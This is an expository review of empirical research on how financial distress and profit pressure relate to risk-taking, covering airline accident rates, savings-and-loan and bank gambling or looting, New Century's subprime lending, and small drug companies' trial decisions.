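Most of these studies measure profit by the operating margin, the share of revenue left after operating expenses. An airline that takes in $100 million and spends $97 million on its operations has a margin of 3%. It still has to pay interest out of that 3%, so an airline with heavy debts may be close to failure on a margin that would be comfortable for a rival without debt.

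### Counting rare events

The NTSB defines an accident as an event involving death, serious injury or substantial damage to an aircraft. Most accidents are not crashes. The 915 accidents in a 2013 study by the management researcher Peter Madsen ranged from fatal crashes to a collision between a plane and a baggage cart, according to BYU, where he was a professor. An incident is a less serious event that endangered a flight or could have done so.

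Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, studied 35 large US passenger airlines from 1957 to 1986. In the 1980s, these airlines had about three accidents and 87 reported incidents per million departures. At that rate, an airline with 100,000 flights a year has a 74% chance of having no accidents in a year. If its flights became twice as dangerous, the chance would still be 55%. A year without accidents is therefore weak evidence that an airline is safe, and researchers have to combine data from many airlines over many years.

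Combining airlines creates another problem, because they fly in very different conditions. Rose found that Alaskan carriers had about three and a half times the accident rate of comparable airlines elsewhere. Researchers who ignored Alaska's weather could easily mistake its effect on accidents for an effect of airlines' finances.

Incidents are common enough to give clearer statistics than accidents do, but airlines report many of them themselves. A careful airline may report more and so look more dangerous than a careless one. In Rose's data, international flights had a higher accident risk than domestic ones but only 1–5% as many reported incidents as she would have expected. She thought part of the gap came from airlines failing to report what happened abroad, where the FAA was less likely to find out.

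### Profits and accidents at 35 US airlines

Rose related each airline's accidents to its margin in the previous year. She used the earlier margin because an accident is expensive, so a low margin in the same year might be a result of the accident. Her basic model was

expected accidents = departures × exp(*a* − 0.969 × *m* + other factors)

Here *m* is the previous year's margin (0.05 for 5%) and *a* is a constant. The other factors include average flight length, the airline's experience, its share of international flights and the year. Each extra percentage point of margin goes with about 1% fewer accidents per departure. A rise of 7.6 points (one standard deviation in her data) would cut a typical rate by 7.4%, from 3.42 to 3.17 accidents per million departures. If profits and accidents were unrelated, chance would produce an estimate at least this far from zero about 7% of the time.

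Bad management could explain the link between airlines' finances and their accident rates, because bad managers may both lose money and neglect safety. Rose therefore compared each airline with its own average over the period, which removes any lasting difference in the quality of management. The estimated link became stronger and more precise. This is good but not conclusive evidence against that explanation, because an airline's management can also get worse during the period.

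She also divided the airlines by size. The table shows what her estimates imply for a ten-point fall in margin, based on comparing each airline with itself over time. The incident figures cover only 1981 to 1986.

| Average departures a year | Airlines | Change in accident rate | Change in reported incident rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 75,000 | 15 | +32% | +52% |
| 75,000 to 225,000 | 14 | +20% | +31% |
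| Over 225,000 | 6 | +7% | −7% |

The 7% rise in accidents at the largest airlines could easily be chance. The accident data were too sparse to prove that the effect depends on size, but the incident data showed a clear difference. Rose suggested that the FAA might constrain the largest airlines more tightly, or that these airlines could raise money more easily in a bad year. Even her "small" airlines were fairly large, because she had to leave out commuter carriers for lack of data.

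Whether a shortage of cash caused the extra accidents is less clear. Rose also related incidents to working capital, the assets an airline could soon turn into cash minus the bills it must soon pay. If survival pressure were the cause, small airlines with more working capital should have had fewer incidents, but after allowing for profit margins they had more. Small airlines that could cover their interest payments more easily also reported more incidents. Rose found these results difficult to interpret. Her study is therefore better evidence about low profits than about the danger of running out of money.

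### Later studies

Several later studies agree with hers. Dionne and colleagues (1997), in *Debt, moral hazard and airline safety*, studied Canadian airlines from 1976 to 1987. According to a review in Pérez-Granja, Pérez-Sánchez and Pérez-Rodríguez (2024), *Assessing economic performance and aviation accidents*, Dionne and colleagues found that less profitable airlines, especially small ones, had more accidents, and that maintenance spending was directly related to safety. Raghavan and Rhoades (2005), in *Revisiting the relationship between profitability and air carrier safety*, also linked lower profitability to more accidents, using US data through 2002.

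Noronha and Singal (2004), in *Financial health and airline safety*, found that US airlines with better bond ratings had fewer mishaps between 1983 and 1998. Bond ratings reflect how likely a firm is to repay its debts, so they come closer to measuring threats to its survival. However, rating agencies are slow to change their ratings, and many small airlines are unrated. Noronha and Singal also pointed out that an airline can raise its profits for a while by spending less on safety. If many airlines did this, some of the most profitable would also be among the most dangerous, and the harm from financial trouble would be harder to detect.

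*Reducing airline accident risk and saving lives* (Khadivar, Murphy and Walker, 2024) has the largest sample, covering 372 airlines in 70 countries from 1990 to 2016. Profitable airlines had fewer accidents, and so did airlines with well-qualified directors and stable leadership. A companion study, *Flying safe* (Khadivar, Fardnia and Walker, 2025), took financial health into account and still found more accidents at airlines whose directors were less qualified, held too many other posts or changed often. Countries with stricter regulation and better air transport infrastructure had safer airlines. Directors often leave when a company is losing money, so it is hard to tell how much of a struggling airline's accident risk comes from the losses and how much from turnover among its leaders.

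Wang, Hofer and Dresner (2013), in *Financial condition, safety investment and accident propensity in the US airline industry*, examined whether a shortage of money causes accidents by reducing spending on safety. They found that spending more on safety reduced accidents, and that having accidents led airlines to spend more, but an airline's financial condition did not appear to affect its safety spending or its accidents. They measured financial condition by Altman's bankruptcy score, so this result counts directly against the idea that airlines near failure are more dangerous.

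To avoid confounding by bad management, Stamolampros (2022), in *Economic Pressures on Airlines' Safety Performance*, looked at pressures that individual airlines can't control, such as the price of fuel, which makes up 20–30% of their operating costs. In monthly data for the whole US industry, accidents and incidents rose with fuel prices, short-term interest rates and stock market volatility. He then tested whether these pressures worked through managers' decisions or through unhappy staff. He used health and safety violations as a proxy for managers' decisions, and measured staff mood from online reviews of their employers. Managers' decisions seemed the more likely route. But industry totals can't show whether the extra accidents happened at the airlines that were short of money.

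### Danger near the profit target

Madsen's study of 133 US airlines from 1990 to 2007 compared each airline's profits with a goal, or aspiration level, based roughly on its recent performance. According to BYU, accidents were most likely when profits were very close to the goal, and each 10% deviation in either direction went with a 7% lower likelihood of an accident, so safety did not simply improve with profits. The same pattern appeared in 5,829 incidents. The review by Pérez-Granja and colleagues instead reports that he found more accidents below the goal and fewer above it, but Madsen told BYU that the risk fell in both directions.

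Madsen thought that people take risks to reach a goal without necessarily realizing it. This might happen mainly when they are close to the goal, because a small saving can be enough to reach it. An airline that is $2 million short of its goal can close the gap by postponing $2 million of maintenance until January. Postponing maintenance can't close a gap of $200 million, so managers of an airline that far short gain little by trying, and managers of an airline $200 million ahead have no need to.

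Pressure to meet a profit goal is quite different from pressure to survive. An airline that narrowly misses its goal may be rich, and in Madsen's results it is more dangerous than one whose profits have collapsed. His results also conflict with the version of Cyert and March's theory in which managers take more risks the further they fall below their target. Managers far below target may be thinking about survival instead of the target, or may have lost hope of reaching it that year.

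Rose measured an airline's margin, while Madsen measured how far the airline was from a goal that changes with its results. The table applies a simple version of each finding to four invented airlines.

| Usual margin | Latest margin | If risk falls as profit rises | If risk peaks at the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | Safer | More dangerous |
| −2% | −2% | More dangerous | More dangerous |
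| 8% | −6% | More dangerous | Safer |
| −2% | 10% | Safer | Safer |

The two results are consistent for the airline that loses a little money every year and the one that suddenly recovers. They conflict for the steadily profitable airline and, more importantly, for the one that has just fallen from a healthy profit to a heavy loss, which is probably under the most pressure to survive of the four.

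Madsen believed that his pattern could explain why earlier studies disagreed. If risk rises as profits approach an airline's goal and falls once they pass it, fitting a single straight line will give different results depending on the sample. Higher profits will seem to make flying safer if most of the airlines have beaten their goals, and more dangerous if most have missed them.

Pérez-Granja and colleagues applied a standard model to 94 US airlines from 1991 to 2018 and, contrary to Rose, found that higher margins were associated with more accidents. They then used a model that separates whether an airline had any accidents from how many it had. In this model, more profitable airlines were less likely to have any accident in a given quarter, but their expected number of accidents was higher once the model accounted for this. Only 8% of the quarters with an accident had more than one, so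 the second result depends on few cases. The data also include a quarter in which an airline's income was about 51 times its operating costs, an extreme value that could easily distort the estimates.

They also sorted the airlines into four groups by profit margin. Expected accidents per quarter were about 0.05 in the least profitable group, 0.20 and 0.21 in the middle two, and 0.08 in the most profitable. These figures resemble Madsen's pattern, but they are per airline rather than per flight. An airline with 10,000 flights a quarter and 0.05 expected accidents is more than twice as dangerous per flight as one with 100,000 flights and 0.20. If the middle groups contain the biggest airlines, their size could explain most of the pattern.

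### Closer inspection and fewer flights

Struggling airlines might also look safe in Madsen's data because the FAA watches them more closely. Under FAA guidance that Groff described in 2008, inspectors should monitor a carrier more closely when it is in financial trouble. If they find violations, the agency can issue warnings, fine the carrier or suspend its operating certificate.

*Public and Private Safety Enforcement in the Air Transportation Industry* (Funari, 2011) describes how the inspection system changed during this period. Until 1998 the FAA spread its scheduled inspections equally across passenger airlines. It then phased in a system that directs inspectors to the airlines with the highest risk, using 28 indicators such as fleet age and changes in senior management. If closer inspection explains Madsen's result, airlines far below their goals should have become safer, relative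 to others, mainly after 1998. But local offices planned about 80% of inspections under the old system, so inspectors could already have been paying extra attention to weak airlines.

Inspection also would not explain why airlines far above their goals were safe. And an airline far below its goal is not necessarily in financial trouble. If its margin has fallen from 15% to 5%, it still makes a good profit and might not attract an inspector's attention.

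The FAA's fines are unlikely to be the explanation either. Between 1990 and 2006 the average fine was $25,000, and nearly 57% were below $10,000, which is little for an airline with millions of dollars in quarterly revenue. Funari found that these fines had a negligible effect on the safety of major US airlines. Lawsuits seemed to work better. Ten more lawsuits in a quarter were associated with 0.5 to 1 fewer injuries later. She also found that financial distress worsened airlines' safety records. Her data cover almost the same years as Madsen's, so changes in the industry since the 1980s can't be the only reason for the conflict with Rose.

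An airline in financial trouble may also fly less, which could lower its accident rate without anyone making a decision about safety. The remaining flights may be safer if the airline retires its oldest aircraft first and lays off its newest pilots. A thinner schedule may also give ground crews more time, which could prevent some collisions with baggage carts. Fewer flights alone can't explain the results, because Rose measured accidents per departure and Madsen also took the number of departures into account.

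Regulation may also hide some of the effect of an airline's finances on safety. As Khadivar and colleagues point out, an airline with poor finances may be unable to ignore safety standards even if its managers want to. A weak link between profits and accidents in a heavily regulated industry is therefore poor evidence that finances would matter as little in an industry with few rules.

### Replacing aircraft after an accident

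Less profitable airlines may respond more strongly to a serious accident. Vibha Gaba and Henrich Greve (2019) studied whether airlines around the world sold aircraft models that seemed less safe after a hull loss, an accident that leaves an aircraft permanently unfit to fly. Replacing aircraft is expensive, because airlines usually sell at a discount and buy at a premium, so one might expect rich airlines to do it more.

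INSEAD Knowledge's *How Airlines Manage Conflicts Between Profits and Safety* reports that less profitable airlines were more inclined to sell aircraft after a hull loss. Among airlines with above-average safety records, those with low profits increased their aircraft sales by 55%, compared with 29% for those with high profits. Among airlines with below-average records, those with low profits were 50% more likely to sell than those with high profits. Less profitable airlines were also more inclined to sell when press coverage of their aircraft was at its worst.

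Gaba and Greve's explanation is that managers of a financially weak airline worry about its survival, and another crash could put it out of business. A rich airline can survive a scandal. This fits March and Shapira's idea of a survival point, applied to a case where an accident is the main threat to the company.

But an airline may also sell aircraft to raise cash. After a crash, passengers may avoid a weak airline, leaving it with too many aircraft and too little money. It might then sell some even if its managers thought they were safe. A researcher could separate the two motives by checking whether the airline replaced the aircraft it sold with safer ones or just became smaller. Unless the buyer scraps the aircraft, any danger the model poses is passed on to another airline's passengers.

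In INSEAD's *Less profitable airlines are more safety conscious than highly profitable ones*, Greve explains that top managers choose the fleet and know that a crash could ruin the company. Employees further down, who are not responsible for the company's survival, may cut costs elsewhere without understanding how this affects safety. He adds that top managers may suspect this and replace aircraft to compensate. A struggling airline could therefore have a newer fleet but worse maintenance, and Gaba and Greve did not conclude that such airlines are safer overall.

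### Distress and court protection

Bankruptcy offers a way to separate the effects of survival pressure from other effects of poor finances, because it can make an airline's immediate position more secure. An airline that files to reorganize can usually keep flying while a court holds off its creditors. *Have the Major U.S. Air Carriers Finally Turned the Corner?* counts more than 175 US airlines that have filed for bankruptcy since 1982.

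Phillips and Sertsios (2013), in *How Do Firm Financial Conditions Affect Product Quality and Pricing?*, compared airlines in financial distress with airlines in bankruptcy. They measured quality by rates of mishandled baggage and on-time flights, and allowed for the possibility that poor service had caused the financial trouble. Quality fell when airlines were in distress, but bankruptcy did not have the same effect.

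Court protection might have this effect because it gives an airline time. Suppose an airline has $40 million in cash, and each month it loses $2 million on its flights and pays its lenders another $6 million. Its cash will last five months. If a bankruptcy filing suspends half of the payments to lenders, the cash will last eight months, and the court may also let the airline borrow more. Spending on quality brings in money only later, when satisfied customers return, so it makes more sense for an airline that expects to be flying next year.

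Bankruptcy also changes who controls the airline. Creditors can object to its plans, and a judge must approve major decisions outside its ordinary business. The creditors and the judge may be less willing than the owners to risk the airline's remaining assets. Both explanations predict better quality in bankruptcy, so the baggage figures can't show which is right.

Lost bags are also a poor guide to maintenance. Passengers notice a missing suitcase but can't see a skipped inspection, so an airline that wants to save money without losing customers has more reason to cut inspections than baggage handling, though the FAA's minimum standards limit how far maintenance can fall. Airlines that expect to survive are also more likely to seek court protection than to close at once, which would make bankrupt airlines look better than distressed ones even if that protection had no effect. Comparing overdue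 repairs at the same airlines before and after they filed for bankruptcy would be a better test of safety.

### What a weak airline's accounts can predict

Most of the studies suggest that lower profits tend to go with somewhat more accidents, most clearly at smaller airlines. They don't show that the risk of accidents keeps growing as an airline approaches failure. Madsen's results suggest the opposite for airlines that fall far below their recent performance, and Wang and colleagues' measure of bankruptcy risk did not predict accidents.

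Even if Rose's larger estimates are right, the added danger is small for any one airline. Suppose an airline with 50,000 flights a year normally has three accidents per million departures. If a ten-point fall in its margin raised that rate by 32%, the airline would have about one extra accident every 20 years, and it would probably not be fatal. Madsen warned passengers not to choose an airline on the basis of his findings. Such findings are more useful to a regulator that oversees dozens of small airlines, because it can use them to decide where to send its inspectors next.

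None of these studies measured what managers or mechanics believed about the danger, so they can't separate the effect of finances on safety judgments from the effect on spending or on how much risk people knowingly accepted. A researcher would need the airline's maintenance records to do that, including records of defects that staff examined and decided not to repair.

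## Banks and drug developers close to failure

A failing bank may be able to save itself with one large bet on property prices, and a small drug company may have only one drug to bet on, but no single flight could save an airline in trouble. Gambling for resurrection should therefore be easier to find in banking and drug development than in aviation.

### Why deposit insurance can reward gambling

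Lenders who expect a borrower to gamble usually charge a higher interest rate, which can take away its owners' gain from gambling. A bank's depositors have little reason to demand a higher rate if the government has insured their deposits. They will leave their money in a weak bank at the ordinary rate, and the insurer will bear the loss if the bank fails.

Suppose a bank has $100 million in safe loans and owes insured depositors $98 million, so its owners have a stake of $2 million. They could swap the safe loans for property loans with an even chance of being worth $110 million or $84 million. The property loans are worth only $97 million on average, but they would leave the owners with either $12 million or nothing, an average of $6 million. The insurer would pay $14 million half the time. On average, the owners would gain $4 million from the swap and the insurer would lose $7 million.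 An insurance premium that rose with the bank's risk could remove this incentive, but a flat premium would not.

### The savings-and-loan crisis

The best-known example is the collapse of US savings and loan institutions, or thrifts, which took deposits and made fixed-rate mortgages. *Government Assistance and Moral Hazard* (Sharma, 2022) describes how interest rates rose sharply in the early 1980s, so thrifts paid depositors much more than they earned on old mortgages. Many failed between 1981 and 1983. Policymakers responded by letting thrifts make riskier loans, invest directly in property and hold less capital (the owners' own money). New accounting standards also let some thrifts count as solvent that would have been insolvent under the old ones. Many thrifts lent heavily in oil-producing states. When oil prices plummeted in 1986, property prices there fell too, and a second, larger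 wave of failures lasted until 1992.

Some thrifts, called stock thrifts, belonged to shareholders, and others, called mutuals, belonged to their depositors. The owners of a mutual have less reason to gamble, because no separate shareholders can profit at the depositors' expense. Esty (1997), in *Organizational form and risk taking in the savings and loan industry*, found that stock thrifts had more variable profits than mutuals from 1982 to 1988. Thrifts that converted from mutual to stock ownership also invested more in risky assets, and their profits became more variable.

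In a companion paper, *A case study of organizational form and risk shifting*, Esty compared two thrifts that were similar until 1983. One converted to stock ownership and only then adopted a riskier strategy. It made large payments to its controlling shareholders before it failed.

The difference between the two kinds of thrift reappeared twenty years later. In *Organizational Form and Thrift Risk During the US Housing Boom and Bust*, Balla, Prescott and Rosenberger (2025) found that small mutual thrifts failed at a much lower rate than small stock thrifts from 2007 to 2013, even after accounting for local economic shocks and other differences between them.

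These comparisons show that it matters who keeps the profits from a gamble. They are weaker evidence about the effects of distress, because a healthy stock thrift also has shareholders who would profit. Managers who already wanted to take more risk may also have been more eager to convert.

Sharma's results suggest that the prospect of closure can even make owners more careful. Until 1989, the thrifts' insurer used public money to keep some failed thrifts open. In February 1989, the government announced that it would close the insurer and set up a new agency, which at first could only sell or liquidate failed thrifts. Stock thrifts then shifted toward safe securities and away from loans on apartment buildings, relative to mutuals. Sharma estimates that if rescues had remained possible, stock thrifts would have lent another $2.14 billion and held $4.5 billion less in securities. However, their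 construction loans rose modestly.

Stock thrifts did not take more risk once failure became more final, which suggests that fear of closure was not enough to make owners gamble. The hope of rescue seems to have encouraged them to take risks. But a rescue could also make owners more careful, by giving them future profits to protect. Sharma thinks this second effect was weaker because the insurer often rescued thrifts whether a recession or bad management had caused their losses.

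### Owners who wanted the money out

Some thrift owners may have been looting their firms rather than trying to save them. Akerlof and Romer (1993), in *Looting*, argued that owners may deliberately bankrupt a firm if they can take more out of it than it is worth. In their model, owners run the firm properly if its true value is greater than the most they can pay themselves. If its value is less, they take the maximum payment and leave the government with the debts.

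Suppose a thrift is worth $10 million but weak accounting rules let its owner withdraw $15 million. She takes the $15 million and no longer cares what happens to the thrift. If making $100 million of worthless loans would help her report the profits that justify the withdrawal, she will make them. The public can therefore lose many times what she gains.

Akerlof and Romer thought gambling could not explain why many thrifts had lent so carelessly. A lender gambling on a risky loan still wants to know who the borrower is, but some thrifts didn't even have borrowers fill out applications. Akerlof and Romer also described a 1988 deal in which a Texas thrift gave its parent company real estate in exchange for a group of companies. An investment bank valued the companies at $140.6 million, but by 1990 it was clear they were worth less than nothing.

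Looters don't need the firm to survive, so looting is not a response to survival pressure. In Akerlof and Romer's model, which has no uncertainty, even the owners of a solvent firm will loot it if the rules allow. A researcher who saw only that a thrift had made terrible loans and failed could easily mistake looting for a desperate attempt to save the firm. The remedies also differ, because more capital might make a gambler careful by giving her more to lose, but a looter might just take the new money too.

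### New Century's bet on house prices

New Century Financial Corporation, the second-largest subprime mortgage lender in the United States, lent mainly to people who didn't meet ordinary lending standards. *The Risk-Shifting Hypothesis* (Landier, Sraer and Thesmar, 2012) uses the company's internal records to examine how it changed its lending after 2004.

New Century sold most of its loans but kept about 20% of them as long-term investments. By 2004, debt financed about 90% of its assets. Many of its loans paid a fixed rate while it borrowed at a variable one, so it was badly exposed when the Federal Reserve raised interest rates that year. It then increased interest-only loans from 2% to 20% of its new lending during 2004. Borrowers paid only interest at first, and their payments jumped after about two years. Many would then need to refinance, which they could do only if their house had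 risen in value.

A fall in house prices would probably have bankrupted New Century whatever new loans it made, because of the loans it already held. Its shareholders therefore had little reason to care how new loans would perform in that case. Suppose there is an 80% chance that prices rise and a 20% chance that they fall and the lender fails. It can make either of two loans of $100,000:

| | If prices rise | If prices fall | Average | Gain to shareholders if the lender survives |
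|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loan | $104,000 | $104,000 | $104,000 | $4,000 |
| Interest-only loan | $110,000 | $50,000 | $98,000 | $10,000 |

The interest-only loan loses $2,000 on average, but the shareholders prefer it because other people would bear the loss if prices fell. In this invented case, the lender has only a one in five chance of failing. Landier and colleagues also found, using their own model, that shareholders can favour a bad bet even when their firm is not close to bankruptcy.

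Landier and colleagues' model also predicts that New Century would favour areas where house prices moved most closely with the value of its existing loans, and the data fit this prediction. But the calculation gave the most weight to areas where New Century already lent most, so part of the pattern might reflect the company expanding where it already had offices and contacts. The researchers also found that lenders that had kept more of their own loans in 2003 made more loans with delayed repayment in 2005, although the data covered only a few lenders.

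New Century also changed its written standards. Its annual report for 2003 described a restriction on how it judged whether applicants for interest-only loans could repay. The report for 2004 omitted this restriction from an otherwise similar paragraph. This looks like a decision to accept more risk, but executives who sincerely expected house prices to keep rising could have made the same change.

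William Black, a law scholar and former bank regulator, rejects the idea that New Century was gambling. In *The Worst of the Worst of the Worst* (2015), he calls the company a classic "accounting control fraud", in which the people who control a firm use false accounts to enrich themselves. He says that investigations of failed thrifts had refuted the gambling explanation by 1984. An earlier version of Landier and colleagues' paper, *Going for broke* (2010), contrasts New Century's strategy with looting and argues that the interest-only loans made sense for shareholders.

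The company's payments to shareholders fit either explanation. They rose from 6% of profits in 2003 to 95% in early 2005, as one would expect if the owners wanted to get money out before a collapse. Black's explanation doesn't obviously predict that a fraudulent lender would choose areas whose house prices moved with its old loans. But both explanations could be partly right, since executives might falsify some accounts while hoping the housing boom would continue.

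### What most distressed banks did

New Century and the worst thrifts became famous because they failed so badly, so they are a poor guide to what weak lenders usually do. In *How Important Is Moral Hazard For Distressed Banks?*, Ben-David, Palvia and Stulz (2020) examined the quarterly accounts of 15,915 US commercial banks from 1985 to 1994 and 8,131 from 2005 to 2014, periods that each included a banking crisis.

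They counted a bank as distressed if it was in the bottom tenth on two measures at once. The first was its equity ratio, the owners' money as a share of the bank's assets. The second was a Z-score, which differs from Altman's score of the same name:

*Z* = (average return on assets + equity ratio) / standard deviation of return on assets

The Z-scores use returns calculated over four quarters. A score of 8 means the bank's return would have to fall by about eight times its usual swing to use up the owners' money. The typical bank scored about 93 in the first period and 160 in the second, while the bottom tenth scored below 18 in the first and below 31 in the second.

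About 4% of the observations in the first period and 3% in the second met both conditions. Distress raised a bank's chance of failing within three years by 21 percentage points in the first period and 23 in the second, when about 2% of all banks failed within that time. Most of the distressed banks still survived, but distress is a much better measure of survival pressure than a missed profit target.

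Distressed banks were losing about 7% of their equity every quarter, so their equity ratio (equity as a share of assets) would have fallen if they had done nothing. Instead, it rose by about 0.8 percentage points over the next year, relative to other banks. This is a large change for banks whose average ratio was 4.3% in the first period and 5.7% in the second.

They achieved it by shrinking and finding new capital. In the first period, their total assets fell by 8.3% over a year relative to those of other banks, their loans by 8.9% and their staff by 7.1%. They cut dividends by about a quarter in that period and by slightly more in the second. They also paid depositors slightly lower interest rates and took fewer deposits, whereas a bank that wanted to gamble would need to attract more.

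Their measured risk also fell. Z-scores more than doubled in the first period, and earnings became steadier in both. The share of loans that borrowers were repaying rose in the first period but showed no clear change in the second. Total assets, weighted by how risky regulators consider them, fell in the second period. Ben-David and colleagues also found that distressed banks' loans to their own executives declined.

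During the financial crisis of 2009 to 2011, distressed banks strengthened themselves less. Their equity ratio rose by about 0.8 points if they received government capital through the Troubled Asset Relief Program, and by about 0.3 points if they did not. Investors may have assumed that regulators would let the unaided banks close.

*Do Distressed Banks Really Gamble for Resurrection?* (2019), an earlier version of the paper, said that none of the results was consistent with gambling for resurrection. The 2020 version concludes only that the temptation to gamble doesn't dominate the behaviour of the average distressed bank, which might have cut its risk further without that temptation.

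#### Risks that the accounts could miss

Some of the fall in measured risk may be automatic. Suppose a bank with an equity ratio of 5% loses 1% of its assets in one quarter and earns 0.2% in each of the other three. Its Z-score is about 8, so it probably counts as distressed. If it earns 0.2% in three quarters of the next year and 0.1% in the fourth, its Z-score rises to more than 100, even if it holds the same loans. The cuts in dividends and lending are stronger evidence because somebody had to decide on them.

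A bank could also take a risk that doesn't show up until later. The interest-only loans made by New Century, which was not a commercial bank, show how this might happen. According to *Going for broke*, the loans went mainly to people with high incomes and good credit scores, and payments stayed low for about two years. A bank that switched to such loans might therefore report steadier earnings and more reliable borrowers the following year, while becoming much more exposed to a fall in house prices.

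Ben-David and colleagues thought it unlikely that distressed banks in general were hiding extra risk, because the banks would have had to distort several measures at once and deceive the businesses that dealt with them. Most of the measures also continued to improve in the second year. However, a few banks could have hidden extra risk without affecting the averages.

Suppose 95 of 100 distressed banks raise their equity ratio by one percentage point and the other five gamble, lowering theirs by two. The average ratio still rises by 0.85 points, close to the actual result. Suppose also that the expected cost to the insurer was originally $1 million per bank. If that cost falls to $0.8 million for each careful bank and rises to $10 million for each gambler, the insurer's total expected cost rises from $100 million to $126 million. A regulator could therefore have good reason to worry about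 the few weak banks that gamble, even if most become safer.

Banks that fail also drop out of the data. To address this, Ben-David and colleagues looked only one quarter ahead, which gave similar results, and separately examined banks that later failed. These banks mostly shrank too, and their leverage rose mainly because of their losses. In the first period, however, they paid higher deposit rates than distressed banks that survived. They may have been gambling, or trying to stop frightened depositors from leaving.

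The study's biggest gap is that it excludes thrifts. Its first period covers the savings-and-loan crisis, but thrifts had different owners, rules and accounting standards from commercial banks, so the study doesn't directly contradict Esty or Akerlof and Romer.

Other studies of lenders have also produced conflicting results. In their review of earlier work, Ben-David and colleagues describe one study in which US banks took more risk after their share price slumped, and another in which insurance companies hit hard by the financial crisis took less. Among Italian banks whose profits had fallen sharply, about a third recovered, and those that did had cut lending to their riskiest borrowers.

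### Restrictions that tighten as capital falls

In 1991, Congress tried to remove the opportunity to gamble by adopting a rule called prompt corrective action. Supervisors must restrict a bank more tightly as its capital falls, with the aim of closing or selling the bank before its losses reach the deposit insurer. A bank with too little capital must have a plan to rebuild its capital. It can't pay dividends or take brokered deposits, which brokers collect from many savers and place with banks that offer good rates.

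The ban on dividends makes looting harder, and the limit on deposits makes it harder to grow quickly through new bets. But the rule depends on accurate accounts. Under the generous accounting standards of the 1980s, an insolvent thrift might have appeared to have enough capital to escape the restrictions.

Prompt corrective action might explain why distressed banks were cautious, since the law left some of them little choice. Ben-David and colleagues tested this by excluding the banks restricted by the law from their analysis, and their conclusions did not change. The remaining banks may still have been careful because they feared the restrictions would soon apply to them. But distressed banks were already cutting their leverage before 1991, so the law can't be the whole explanation.

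Distressed banks raised their equity ratios by over 50% more just after the law than before it, which suggests that the law helped. But the effect had disappeared by the second period, and Ben-David and colleagues could not explain why. Even before the law, regulators could order a bank to stop paying dividends, so weak banks were not entirely free to choose in any period.

### Drug companies with one main candidate

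A small drug company that stops developing its only drug may have nothing left to do. According to Conter and Ion (2025), only about 21% of drugs that enter the first phase of human trials win approval. If each drug's chances were independent, a company with five such drugs would have about a 69% chance that at least one is approved, compared with 21% for a company with one.

Guedj and Scharfstein (2004), in *Organizational Scope and Investment*, tested whether this makes small companies reluctant to abandon a weak drug. They followed 235 cancer drugs that public companies had begun testing in people between 1990 and 2002. Phase I trials usually have fewer than 30 patients and mainly test safety. Phase II trials have up to a few hundred and also test whether the drug works, and Phase III trials may have thousands. In an earlier study, the average costs of the three phases were about $15 million,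 $24 million and $86 million, so a company risks more money with each phase.

Guedj and Scharfstein called a company "early stage" if its annual revenue was no more than $30 million. These companies generally had no drug on the market and only one or two in development. They moved 61% of their drugs into Phase II within two years, compared with 45% for established companies. In Phase II, tumours shrank in about 6% of patients taking early-stage companies' drugs, compared with 12% for established companies. Of the drugs that reached Phase II within two years, regulators eventually approved 8.5% of those from early-stage companies and 28.6% of those from established ones.

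These results suggest that young companies kept developing drugs that an established company would have dropped. They don't seem to have done so in pursuit of larger returns, since their drugs were no more novel on average than those of established companies, and the few that reached the market earned less in their first three years.

#### Too little cash or too few alternatives

Guedj and Scharfstein divided the young companies by whether they had at least $30 million in cash, and found that those with more cash were more eager to continue. This suggests that a shortage of money was not the cause, since it should have made the poorest companies the most eager.

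| | Established companies | Young companies with little cash | Young companies with more cash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs in Phase I | 139 | 55 | 41 |
| Moved to Phase II within two years | 63 (45%) | 28 (51%) | 31 (76%) |
| Of these, moved to Phase III within three years | 22 (35%) | 7 (25%) | 1 (3%) |

The richer young companies were the most likely to start a Phase II trial and by far the least likely to advance beyond it. Tumours shrank in only about 4% of their Phase II patients. The numbers in the bottom row are small, but one success in 31 is hard to reconcile with the idea that these companies had more money because their drugs were better.

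Guedj and Scharfstein's explanation is that managers become attached to their only project. In their model, *p* is the chance that Phase II succeeds, *X* is the value of success, *I* is the cost of the trial and *A* is what the company could get for the drug if it stopped. Managers also gain a private benefit, *b*, from carrying on. They continue if

*p* × *X* − *I* + *b* ≥ *A*

Suppose a successful drug would be worth $200 million, the trial costs $24 million, and the company could instead abandon the drug and sell it for $5 million. An established company whose managers have no favourite drug should continue if the chance of success is at least 14.5%. If carrying on is in itself worth $15 million to the managers of a young company, they will continue if the chance is above 7%. But if the young company has no cash, investors must pay for the trial, and they will refuse unless the chance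 is above 12%. A shortage of cash therefore brings the young company's decision closer to that of the established one.

The private benefit could be the managers' jobs or skills that are useful only for this drug. Guedj and Scharfstein also let it represent excessive optimism about the results. A manager who wants to keep her job may know that the drug will probably fail, while an optimistic one has misjudged the evidence, but both would start the trial.

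A company with $80 million in the bank can pay its staff for years, so its survival is threatened less by a shortage of money than by the loss of its reason to exist. If its only drug fails, shareholders may ask for the remaining money back. Its managers therefore have a strong motive to keep developing the drug and enough cash to do so. The poorer companies may have had the same motive but lacked the money.

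Young companies may also have been worse at choosing or developing drugs. *A Breath of Fresh Air?*, a study of more than 3,000 drug projects from 1980 to 1994, found established companies more innovative than newer ones, even after allowing for differences in the drugs they chose to test. This gap could explain young companies' poor trial results, but it less easily explains why the richer ones were much readier to continue than the poorer ones.

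Later evidence also indicates that a shortage of money tends to stop trials. *Real effects of equity markets on innovation* reports that companies short of finance suspended drug projects, mostly in the early stages, when investors have the least information about whether a drug will work. A struggling company that can't afford trials may therefore expose fewer patients to weak drugs, but also abandon some good ones.

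### From financial bets to patient safety

Evidence that bankers seek or avoid risky loans is only indirect evidence about how a drug company would treat a worrying side effect. A bank's owners can profit from taking more risk, but a drug company gains nothing from making its drug more toxic. It gains by continuing development, spending less on the trial or reaching the market sooner, which may put patients in more danger.

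Guedj and Scharfstein's results are closer to a safety decision, but they mostly measure whether a drug works. In their data, a harmless drug that did nothing would count as a failure, while a dangerous one that shrank tumours might count as a success. An ineffective drug could still harm patients if they spent months on it instead of trying something else. The gap between young and established companies hardly changed when the researchers allowed for the rate of toxic reactions in Phase I, but this doesn't show whether young companies were more willing to overlook those reactions.

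Early trial results are also easy to interpret hopefully. If a serious side effect occurs in 1 in 100 patients, a trial with 30 patients has only a 26% chance of showing it even once. A manager with one drug may take its absence as proof of safety, whereas a manager with ten might ask for a larger trial before spending more. To find out whether money affects that judgment, a researcher could give experts the same trial results without the company's name and compare their estimates of danger with those that rich and poor companies recorded at the time.

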